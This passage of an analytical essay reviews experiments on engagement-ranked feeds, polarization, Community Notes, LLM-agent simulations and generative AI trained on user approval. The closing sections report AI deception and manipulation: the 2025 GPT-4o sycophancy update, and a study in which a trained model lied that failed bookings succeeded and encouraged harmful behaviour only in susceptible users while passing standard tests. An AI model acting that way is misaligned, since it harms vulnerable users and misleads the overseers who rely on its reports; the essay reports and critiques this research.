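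A better explanation is the amount of hostile content each treatment removed. Uncivil posts made up 3.2% of Facebook feeds, so cutting them by 43% removed about 1.4 of every 100 posts. The extension on X removed nearly 10 of every 100. If the effect were proportional to the share of posts removed, the Facebook treatment would have warmed people's feelings by about 0.3 degrees, which is too little to detect.

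The amount of hostile content removed may not fully explain the Facebook result. In the other half of Piccardi's experiment, adding only about two hostile posts per hundred cooled people's feelings toward the opposing party by 2.48 degrees. At that rate, removing one or two per hundred from Facebook should have warmed them by about 1.4 degrees, roughly twice the margin of error. However, incivility in a comment on a relative's post may matter less than a politician's attack on the other party, and Facebook's chronological feed also showed people more untrustworthy content.

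The feed people had before the experiment also matters. Nearly everyone on Facebook already had a ranked feed in 2020, so Guess and colleagues could only test what happens when ranking stops. Attitudes did not change when ranking was turned off on either Facebook or X. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on X only when they turned ranking on for people who had avoided it. If the same is true on Facebook, the null result from 2020 is little evidence about what happened when Facebook first ranked people's feeds.

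The two X experiments also appear to conflict. Gauthier's experiment found no detectable effect of X's ranking on affective polarization, even though an audit had found that the ranking amplified hostile political posts, and Piccardi's experiment found that such posts make people colder towards the other party. But X's ranking changes more than the amount of hostility, and it also raised the share of posts from entertainment accounts from 42% to 52%. People may have seen angrier political posts among more entertainment, with little overall effect on how they felt about the parties. Gauthier and colleagues also suggest that party identity and feelings towards parties are harder to change in a few weeks than opinions about current events.

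The share of political content also differed widely between platforms. Politics made up 13.5% of Facebook feeds in 2020, 32% of the posts that Piccardi's participants viewed in 2024, and about half of the ranked posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected in 2023. The studies defined political content differently, but a ranking system has more opportunity to influence political views when more of the feed is political.

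Gauthier and colleagues use their findings about follows to explain why leaving Facebook might have political effects that a chronological feed doesn't. Someone who deactivates her account loses the people she follows as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment by Allcott and colleagues in which a month off Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. But the experiment's polarization index included a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, which people who leave Facebook will naturally answer differently. The experiment's two measures of affective polarization did not change significantly, so it supports the explanation less strongly than its headline result suggests.

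### A treated user among untreated friends

In all three experiments, participants' friends and colleagues mostly kept their usual feeds, so a participant whose own feed had become calmer could still hear about the latest outrage from them. Any shift in what producers post, like the one political parties described after Facebook's 2018 change, reached both treated and untreated users.

A simple model shows how far an experiment could misjudge the effect of changing everyone's feed. Suppose that a new feed directly moves each user's view by an amount d, and that people also move by a fraction k of the average shift among their friends. If researchers treat one person in a thousand, her friends hardly shift at all, and the experiment measures d. If the platform changes everyone's feed, the total shift T includes the influence of friends who have shifted too:

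T = d + kT, which gives T = d/(1 − k)

The population moves twice as far as the experiment indicates if k is 0.5, and five times as far if k is 0.8. At 0.8, an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, about the smallest the Facebook experiment could detect, would become 0.15. If people instead react against their friends, k is negative, and at −0.5 the population moves only two-thirds as far. None of the three experiments measured k, so multiplying their results by a large factor is guesswork.

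Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, noted in a letter to *Science* that systems that suggest friends, pages and groups may also polarize people's connections. Reordering a feed leaves those connections in place. Gauthier and colleagues captured some of this effect on X because participants could follow new accounts, but a person's whole network takes years to form.

Participants would have seen a different chronological feed in 2020 if platforms had never adopted ranking. The accounts and groups in that feed had grown up under ranking, which hid most of their posts from any one person. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the mix of posts on Facebook works well only when the platform ranks them. Without ranking, a person would see every post from every group she has joined, and nothing would limit accounts that post constantly. If Facebook abolished ranking for everyone,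 some groups would probably post less and many people would leave others.

Researchers could reduce these problems by assigning whole groups of connected people to the same feed. If everyone in a town switched together, the experiment would include what they said to each other, though not what national newspapers and parties chose to post. The experiment would also need many towns, because people in the same town resemble each other and react to the same local events. A thousand participants in ten towns therefore provide much less information than a thousand scattered across the country.

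### Did polarization follow internet use?

Surveys of whole populations include all of these indirect effects, although they can't isolate the effect of ranking as an experiment can. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that between 1996 and 2012, polarization in the United States grew most in the demographic groups least likely to use the internet and social media, chiefly older people. If social media had driven this growth, it should have been largest among the people who used social media most.

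This makes it hard to attribute most of the increase to the early internet. It is weaker evidence about engagement ranking, because the data end four years before Twitter introduced its ranked feed and six years before Facebook's change to "meaningful social interactions". Older people might also have heard online arguments from television presenters and politicians who picked them up from feeds. But this would explain the pattern only if the indirect influence on people who were hardly online was stronger than the direct influence on people who were online.

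The same economists compared affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other side, across a dozen wealthy democracies over about forty years. In the United States it roughly doubled, from about 25 to 50 degrees, an increase of about 1.1 standard deviations. No other country in the study had so large an increase, and in about half of them polarization fell. People in all these countries adopted the same large platforms. If ranked feeds had a strong polarizing effect everywhere, something else must have outweighed it in the countries where polarization fell.

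Feeds could still do more damage in some political systems than in others. With two dominant parties, an attack on one automatically helps the other, whereas a voter in a country with six parties may like several of them. Larger changes in a country's politics might also hide a small effect of feeds. But the comparison is evidence against the idea that ranked feeds alone are enough to produce an American level of hostility.

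Timing also limits how much of the rise in polarization ranked feeds can explain. American polarization was already rising in 1978, 26 years before Facebook existed. If it rose at a steady pace until 2020, the last ten years account for about six of the 25 degrees. Even if ranked feeds caused all of that decade's increase, the other 19 degrees would need a different explanation. The effect could still be substantial, since six degrees is about three times the change Piccardi and colleagues produced in a week.

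### Value surveys and the arrival of ranked feeds

Surveys of values are also relevant, because dislike of a political party isn't a value in the sense used in the selection argument. If ranking sped up selection on values, some values should have started to change faster after ranked feeds spread in the 2010s.

Polls on same-sex marriage, one of the moral changes that Jansson discusses, show how hard such a break is to find. In Gallup's polls, support among Americans rose from 27% in 1996 to 44% in 2010, 53% in 2011 and 71% in 2022. Whether the rise accelerated depends on the year chosen as the dividing line. Support grew by 1.2 points a year before 2010 and 2.3 points a year after it, but by 1.7 points a year before 2011 and 1.6 after it, so one unusual poll can create or remove the break. Even if the acceleration were real, court rulings and the growing number of openly gay people could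 explain it as easily as ranking could.

The World Values Survey has asked people about religion, family, authority and tolerance since 1981, in rounds several years apart. Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed its data from 76 countries up to 2022 in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024). They found that national values had moved apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, with rich Western countries moving away from the rest. Global platforms have evidently not made the world's values uniform so far. But the divergence covers four decades, and the study did not test whether the pace changed when platforms began to rank their feeds.

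The European Social Survey would suit such a test better, because it has included questions based on Schwartz's values every two years since 2002. But smartphones, social media and ranked feeds reached all of Europe within a few years of one another, so no country can serve as a comparison that had smartphones but not ranked feeds.

Comparing generations may be more promising. If people form most of their values when they are young, ranking would affect teenagers more than their grandparents, and the values of a whole population would change slowly, as one generation replaced another. Researchers could check whether people who grew up with ranked feeds hold different values at 30 than their parents did at 30, and whether that gap is wider than the one between their parents and grandparents. The first people who had ranked feeds as teenagers are only now reaching 30.

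## Ranking by stated values or by agreement across groups

Engagement ranking scores posts only by the reactions they are predicted to get, not by whether they are good. A platform could keep the rest of the system and score posts by something else, such as how well they fit values a user has chosen, or whether people who usually disagree with each other approve of them. If such a feed spread better values and kept doing so, the problem would be the engagement objective, which companies can change. Ranking itself would be the problem if producers learned to exploit every objective in the same way.

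### A feed with nineteen sliders

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and colleagues describe a feed that users adjust with 19 sliders, one for each of Schwartz's values. Each slider sets a weight between −1 and 1. GPT-4o, a language model, scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, where 0 means the post doesn't express the value or contradicts it. The system multiplies each score by the user's weight for that value and adds up the results, much as X does with predicted reactions.

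Suppose a user sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and power to −1, and leaves the other sliders at 0. The posts and labels here are invented.

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer thanks neighbours who helped after a flood | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| A runner gives her first marathon time | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| A joke about the weather | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A manager boasts about how many people he has dismissed | 0 | 4 | 5 | −3 |

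The joke scores 0 however funny it is, so the method tends to promote posts that express values over posts that are merely entertaining. In the experiments, the re-ranked feeds expressed values more strongly overall than X's own feeds.

To check the labels, the researchers used 4,562 posts that at least four people had rated. On a seven-point scale, GPT-4o's labels differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, and a single person's ratings differed from the average of the others by 1.07. The model is about as reliable as one careful reader, but careful readers still disagree by about a point.

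### What users noticed

In the first experiment, 141 Americans saw two versions of their own X feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value they had rated highly in a questionnaire. They correctly identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognized a feed ranked by caring 90% of the time, but did no better than chance with one ranked by avoiding upsetting other people.

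A second experiment gave 250 people the sliders. Those who changed one slider later recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. Some participants who could move all 19 sliders complained of too many options, while others resented being limited to two or five.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the order of posts in the two feeds using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.06, so the rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs. The researchers conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. But a random shuffle would agree on about 50%, so the result shows that X's order is unrelated to users' weights, rather than opposed to them. X had also already chosen all the posts, and that choice may have reflected users'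 values in a way this comparison can't detect.

Posts in X's feeds expressed personal values, especially pleasure and novelty, more strongly than social ones. This finding describes what the feeds contained, while Epstein's audit measured what ranking added, so the two don't conflict.

The experiments show that people can recognize the feed they asked for, but they don't show that people would prefer to use it. Each participant took part in a single session, and nobody had to choose between the two feeds when tired at the end of the day.

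People may also set the sliders to match the person they would like to be. Among the 47 people who could adjust all 19 sliders, re-ranking increased self-transcendence values, such as caring, far more than self-enhancement values, such as wealth. Their weights correlated with their questionnaire answers (0.39 on average), but people can describe themselves too favorably in both. Epstein's audit gives better grounds for trusting such answers, because people's stated values also matched the accounts they followed and the posts they liked.

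### How Community Notes separates helpfulness from viewpoint

Bridging-based ranking favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is in Community Notes, which Twitter launched in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. The algorithm decides which notes the public sees, rather than the order of posts in a feed.

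An early version published a note if 84% of its ratings were "helpful". A large group of like-minded raters could get a note past that rule. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is how lenient this particular rater is.
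- iₙ is the helpfulness of the note, and this is the number that decides publication.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two lean the same way and negative if they lean in opposite ways.

Suppose 80 left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. All are equally lenient, and μ is 0.2. They rate two notes.

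| | Left-leaning raters who approve | Right-leaning raters who approve | All raters who approve | Viewpoint of note | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 95% | 5% | 77% | −0.45 | 0.30 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 |

Note A has more approval overall, but most of it comes from raters who share its viewpoint, and the formula assigns that approval to the viewpoint term: for a left-leaning rater, 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.45) = 0.95. In this simplified case, a note's helpfulness is the average of the two groups' approval rates minus μ, so it doesn't matter that one group is four times as large. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that X publishes notes with a helpfulness of at least 0.4, so Note B would appear and Note A would not.

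The real algorithm has no record of anyone's politics. It estimates all these numbers together from the ratings, and it penalizes large values. In the version that *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) describes, the penalty on helpfulness is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoint. A note therefore gets a high helpfulness score only when shared viewpoints can't explain its good ratings. The penalties also pull the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

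### Slow notes and cautious raters

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, found that people who saw the selected notes were less likely to agree with a misleading claim in surveys or to reshare the post on the platform. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which posts got about 50% fewer reposts if a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it took about 48 hours. Collecting ratings from people with different viewpoints takes time, and a post can keep spreading while that happens.

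The ratings may also have changed in response to the algorithm. In September 2022, Twitter began scoring raters by whether they agreed with a note's eventual verdict, and required newcomers to reach a minimum score before they could write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after the change, and that those who remained had moved towards the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between shared viewpoint and rating fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial posts also received relatively few notes after the change.

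The researchers think that raters learned to anticipate the majority. But a weaker link between viewpoint and rating could also mean that people had begun to judge notes on their merits, which is the programme's aim. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter that October could also have affected the ratings. The researchers found that existing raters shifted more than newcomers, which fits a response to the new rule. They propose weighting raters by their consistency, so that someone who reliably disagrees with the majority can keep her influence.

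Agreement across groups is also an imperfect guide to truth or goodness. Two camps can share a false belief, and a new moral idea often starts in one camp. In 1996, when only a minority of Americans supported same-sex marriage, a post defending it would have had trouble winning approval from both sides. A feed that ranked by such approval might have slowed a change that most Americans now endorse. It would also have slowed many bad ideas, since it demotes any idea that lacks support from both sides, whether good or bad.

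### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested alternative ranking algorithms on live feeds. Expert judges picked three from researchers' submissions, and the organizers added two of their own. Those two used comment-classifying software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that also helped fund them. The paper *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer between September 2024 and February 2025. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a server, which reordered, removed or added posts before the person saw it. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking.

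| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarization, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals took typically conservative positions, or the reverse | Lower, not significant |
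| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Lower, not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible and politically varied news sources | −0.044 standard deviations |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side, which few would call an improvement in itself. Piccardi and colleagues had changed warmth towards the other party by about two degrees, but that figure doesn't include warmth towards people's own party, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

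The result is fragile. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and even if none of the rankings had any effect, ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result. The estimated effects of all five rankings were in the same direction, but the rankings shared a control group. If that group happened to be slightly more polarized, all five would have appeared to reduce polarization. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, down from 16,823 for the first, although the researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between groups. However, the team had registered the pooled analysis in advance, and the effect is close in size to those of earlier experiments.

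The Challenge also found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, on empathy for the other side, or on knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. Diverse Approval, the ranking most like Community Notes, did not significantly reduce polarization.

### The cost to platforms and users

A common objection to all these alternatives is that platforms would lose engagement. In the Challenge, people spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Stray and colleagues infer that platforms don't always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business. But these averages cover only desktop use, while most people use social media on their phones, and time spent is not a measure of revenue. Still, losses this small make it hard to argue that any departure from engagement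 ranking would ruin a platform.

Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The researchers suspect that bad news upset users, that posts contradicting their assumptions were unpleasant, or that the new posts displaced ones they valued. Add News also had the largest estimated effect on polarization. A platform that adopted it would improve people's attitudes towards opponents but give them a feed they liked less, so its aim would differ from giving people what they say they want.

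### Who should choose the objective?

If users set how much weight their feeds give each value, some will remove everything that challenges them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can move a value from its level in the population's feeds, but someone has to set that limit. Users also don't choose Schwartz's list of values or the language model that applies it. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o may favour Western values, and that a platform or government could use the same method to impose its own.

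The hard part of bridging is choosing which groups to bridge. Community Notes finds the main axis of disagreement in its ratings, so no official has to name the groups. But designers still decide how many axes to look for. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fits the same ratings with two axes instead of one. A note could win approval from both sides of the first axis and still offend one side of the second, and an algorithm with a single axis would not check for this.

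The Challenge's organizers chose to reduce hostility between parties, and say they wanted to make conflict constructive rather than eliminate it. Someone whose rights are at stake in an election may still think that she has good reason to dislike the other party, and that nobody asked her before making her feel warmer towards it.

These objections have merit, but they also apply to engagement ranking. X's engineers choose how many likes a reply is worth, and their choice affects which values people see. Leaving the objective alone means accepting the one the company has picked. Sliders at least let users see and change the weights. If platforms offered several rankings, people could compare the results, in line with Vallinder's argument for variety.

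### Producers will learn any score

Producers could also tailor their posts to a new objective. If a feed rewarded caring, a company could write its advertisements in caring language. GPT-4o labels what a post expresses and has no information about how its author behaves, so posts could become kinder in tone without any change in their authors.

Arguments scored highly on the measure of meaningful interaction in Facebook's 2018 change, so a good objective also needs a measure that is hard to satisfy without achieving it. Approval from real opponents is fairly hard to fake. A language model's prediction of opponents' approval, which Diverse Approval used, is probably easier to fake, because a writer could test drafts on a similar model until one passed.

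Stray and colleagues expect the same mechanism to help, by leading journalists and politicians to write more constructively once platforms reward it. Their experiment couldn't test this, because it changed only some users' feeds. Producers could respond this way, or they could find ways around the score. Any ranking selects only for what its score measures. Companies can make the score capture more of what people care about, and correct it faster when producers get around it.

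### A simulated platform without engagement ranking

Changing the objective would help less if the trouble came from users' own choices. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a platform with 500 users, each run by a language model. Each user had a persona describing its background and politics, based on a respondent to a large US election survey. Users could post about the news and repost or follow one another.

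The agents sorted themselves by party, with only about 8% of follows crossing party lines. 10% of posts received 90% of reposts, and more partisan agents had slightly more followers. Half of each agent's timeline consisted of highly reposted posts by strangers, which is a simple form of engagement ranking, so Larooij and Törnberg overstate their result when they say that this happened without recommendation algorithms.

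Their chronological version is a better test because it removed that feature. Attention became much less concentrated, and the most popular agent's follower count fell from 203 to 56. But agents still followed their own party, and the link between partisanship and popularity grew stronger. Of the six changes the researchers tried, ranking by empathy and reasoning most increased the share of follows that crossed party lines, but only to about 13%.

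Larooij and Törnberg blame a loop between reposting and following. People repost what provokes them, their followers discover new accounts through those reposts, and the network grows around provocative posts. In terms of cultural selection, users do the selecting themselves, and ranking adds to that selection.

### Were the agents partisan from the start?

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) have since used the same simulation framework in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* to show how much such results depend on the personas. A typical persona told the agent that it was a strong Democrat, loved Joe Biden and hated Donald Trump. Before the agents had interacted, every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican agents described Democrats in similarly hostile terms.

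The researchers then deleted the statements about love and hate, party identity and past votes from the agents' instructions, without changing the platform. The agents kept their ideology and their views on important problems. Follows across party lines rose from almost none to near the 21.5% that another team had found among US state legislators on Twitter. The original segregation may therefore have come largely from the instructions. No version of the personas matched every real-world measure, so the milder agents haven't been shown to be realistic either. A survey records where a person stands on each issue but often not how much she cares, and a language model given her answers may follow every one as an instruction.

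Other choices also affect simulation results. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, changed only the layout of a persona in a cooperation game. This moved the cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points with one model and by one point with another. Simulations can also err in the opposite direction. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that simulated discussions often drift towards consensus. Larooij and Törnberg's own review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), found that 15 of 35 papers using such simulations had checked them only by subjective judgement.

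Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable comparison between simulated agents and people in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*. In a simulation with 13,835 agents, they added news to some agents' feeds and left others unchanged. The agents with extra news engaged with news more, as people had in a similar experiment. The effects were also similar after the researchers adjusted for how much news each study added. But showing anyone more news gives them more chances to engage with it, so this is an easy test to pass. It is weak evidence of whether simulated agents form parties, friendships or grudges as people do.

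Older data from real users support part of Larooij and Törnberg's case better than their simulation does. Michailidis and colleagues cite a study of politically engaged Twitter users during the 2012 election, in which 33% of liberals followed conservatives and 20% of conservatives followed liberals. Twitter did not introduce its ranked feed until 2016, so people had already sorted themselves by party before then. A better ranking objective would have to work with the networks they had built.

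## AI that generates content as well as selecting it

A feed-ranking system selects from what people have already posted, while a generative model can also write the posts. In 2013, Upworthy's staff wrote headlines, its software tested them on visitors, and Facebook's ranking determined how widely the winners spread. One company can now write, test and distribute content with a single system, and train that system to produce more of whatever did best.

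### More variants, shorter rounds and an audience of one

A generator can easily produce many versions of a message. If how well they hold attention follows a bell curve, the best of ten versions is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 100 is 2.5 better, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 better, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

Repeated rounds of selection help much more than a single larger round. If a system makes ten versions, keeps the best and makes ten new ones that vary around it just as widely, ten rounds produce a gain of about 15 standard deviations from only 100 versions. A real message would stop improving long before that, but many quick rounds would still usually work better than one very large round.

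Testing headlines still takes a lot of people's attention. A site would have to show each of two headlines about 2.1 million times to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.3% advantage, which is the effect of one extra negative word in an Upworthy headline. Upworthy showed each headline about 3,800 times on average, enough to reliably detect only differences of around 60% or more. Even if a model writes a thousand headlines an hour, people still have to read them, unless another model simulates the readers' responses.

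Generation also allows closer tailoring. Suppose half of an app's users respond to a stern message 12% of the time and to a gentle one 4% of the time, while the other half do the reverse. Sending everyone the same message gets an 8% response rate, while sending each person the one they respond to more often gets 12%. A recommender can do this only if somebody has posted both messages, but a generator can write new ones, including for people whose tastes nobody has catered to before.

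A message written for one person may never be copied, so it hardly counts as a successful cultural variant, but the model's tendency to write that kind of message persists. When a company updates its model, the new tendency replaces the old one in every conversation without users having to imitate each other.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the language models behind ChatGPT. The update changed how ChatGPT talked to people, and OpenAI had to reverse it within days. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

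OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The relative weights of the signals shape the result, much as X's weights shape its feed. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations.

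The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this eagerness to please "sycophancy". OpenAI's early assessment was that each change in the update had looked beneficial alone, but that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

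Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released it because the users had reacted well. The company later said that releasing it was the wrong decision.

User approval therefore influenced the update twice, first in training and then in the decision to launch. The launch decision resembles the step in Krueger and colleagues' simulation that copies the best-scoring programs. At OpenAI, training and the launch decision both favoured the same thing, so the launch decision was a poor check on training.

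OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it saw from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

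This is evidence from a real product that training on approval can favour flattery. However, OpenAI published no figures and did not separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes. It also didn't report in its posts whether the flattery changed what anyone believed or did.

### Learning whom to manipulate

A few months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown that training on approval could get much worse. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

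In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error users could not see. Users tended to rate the model badly if it admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel given the weather. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot well if it encouraged them.

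Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible to this kind of encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. It relied on cues in users' backgrounds, such as signs of gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible.

An example with invented approval rates shows why training finds this strategy.

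| Strategy | Approval from the susceptible 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 20% | 70% | 69.0% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encouragement for the susceptible only | 90% | 70% | 70.4% |

Targeting raises approval by 70 percentage points in conversations with susceptible users but by only 1.4 points overall, which a manager might welcome as a minor improvement. The training method learns from individual conversations, so it is exposed to the larger difference. If 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025 had been this susceptible, that would have been ten million people.

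Standard public tests of sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original, presumably because the tests did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour.

The remedies were also unreliable. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice, though it improved the test scores. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the lies about successful bookings in the booking setting, but the model being trained learned to talk people out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

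Williams and colleagues ran no experiments with real people, and they designed the settings so that harmful answers could win approval. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users approve of harmful answers. They also found similar behaviour in the Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Companies now deploy much more capable models, which might be better at finding susceptible users but also go through more safety training and monitoring.

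When the researchers counted rewards over as many as ten steps of a conversation, harmful behaviour increased little beyond what one or two steps had produced. This fits poorly with Russell's fear of systems that plan far ahead. The researchers blame unstable training and expect better methods to change the result, but the manipulation they have measured so far came from seeking almost immediate approval.

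### Posts that win a simulated audience

Williams's model talked to one user at a time, whereas El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over a group. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people commented on both and each chose one. The training reinforced the version the majority preferred. A variant also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

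The table gives results for that variant. A win rate of 50% means the simulated audience liked the trained and untrained models equally. GPT-4o checked each message for false claims against the source material, and human evaluators checked GPT-4o's accuracy.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Messages with false claims before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
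| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to remain truthful. The most quoted figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is for Qwen's social media posts, where the share with false claims rose from about one in sixty to one in twenty-one. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

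The paper's abstract makes some of the trade-offs look neater than they were. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods. The method that produced the sales gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The "gain in sales" is also a 56.3% win rate against the untrained model, not a measured increase in purchases.

False claims can't explain most of the gains. Even if every false post by the trained Qwen model had won its comparison, those posts would have contributed only about 2.4 of the 7.5 points by which the model beat an even split. The rest must have come from other qualities, such as style. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Training rewarded whatever the audience chose, and accuracy sometimes fell as a result. The evidence therefore supports indifference to accuracy better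 than a preference for false claims.

Some of the errors may come from the model training on its own writing rather than from selection. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. Training another copy on versions chosen at random would show how much of the rise in errors the audience's choices had caused.

El and Zou also had real people compare sales pitches. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 56.2% of the time, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. A company could therefore do much of its testing on simulated customers and still please real ones a little more. But the test with real people covered only sales pitches, and the finding about false claims in news posts came from simulation.

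In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) think simulated audiences are valuable for capturing the statistical patterns of whole groups, while the evidence is mixed on whether they reproduce how an individual thinks. Testing messages on simulated audiences may therefore help a company find a message that suits many people before it helps find the best message for a particular person.

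### Feeds made entirely by AI

Two large companies have tried filling a whole feed with generated videos. Meta launched Vibes in September 2025 inside its Meta AI app. Users can generate a video from scratch or remix one from the feed, then share it there, on Instagram or with friends (Kumari, 2026, *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app*). OpenAI released its Sora app on 30 September 2025, with a similar feed and a feature that let people put their own faces, and those of consenting friends, into videos.

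Sora spread quickly at first. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026), it passed a million downloads in about a week and a half, faster than ChatGPT had, and was for a while the top free app in Apple's App Store. iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months* cites estimates by the data firm Appfigures that downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November and fell to about 1.1 million by February. The app earned roughly $2.1 million from purchases over its lifetime.

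OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026, and its *Sora 2 is here* (2025) now carries a notice that the product has been unavailable since 26 April. The company gave no detailed public reason. MacRumors relays a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that closing Sora would free resources for new models. MacRumors also attributes some of the app's loss of popularity to restrictions on using celebrities' likenesses. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported that the company intends to bring Sora back.

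In early 2026, Meta began testing a separate app for Vibes in Brazil and Mexico. The company said Vibes was still growing but gave Kumari's source no usage numbers. It did report that content made with the Meta AI app had tripled in a year. Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App* points out that this comparison is misleading because Vibes had not existed a year earlier.

Sora's decline is evidence that novelty and an unlimited supply of videos are not enough to keep people's attention, although downloads are a poor measure of how long people watched, and an app can close because it costs too much to run. The decline is weaker evidence about a system that learns what to make from each viewer's reactions, because people on Sora and Vibes still thought of the videos, wrote the prompts and decided what to post. The apps made it much easier to add variants but left much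 of the selection to their users.

### The case that stronger AI makes matters worse

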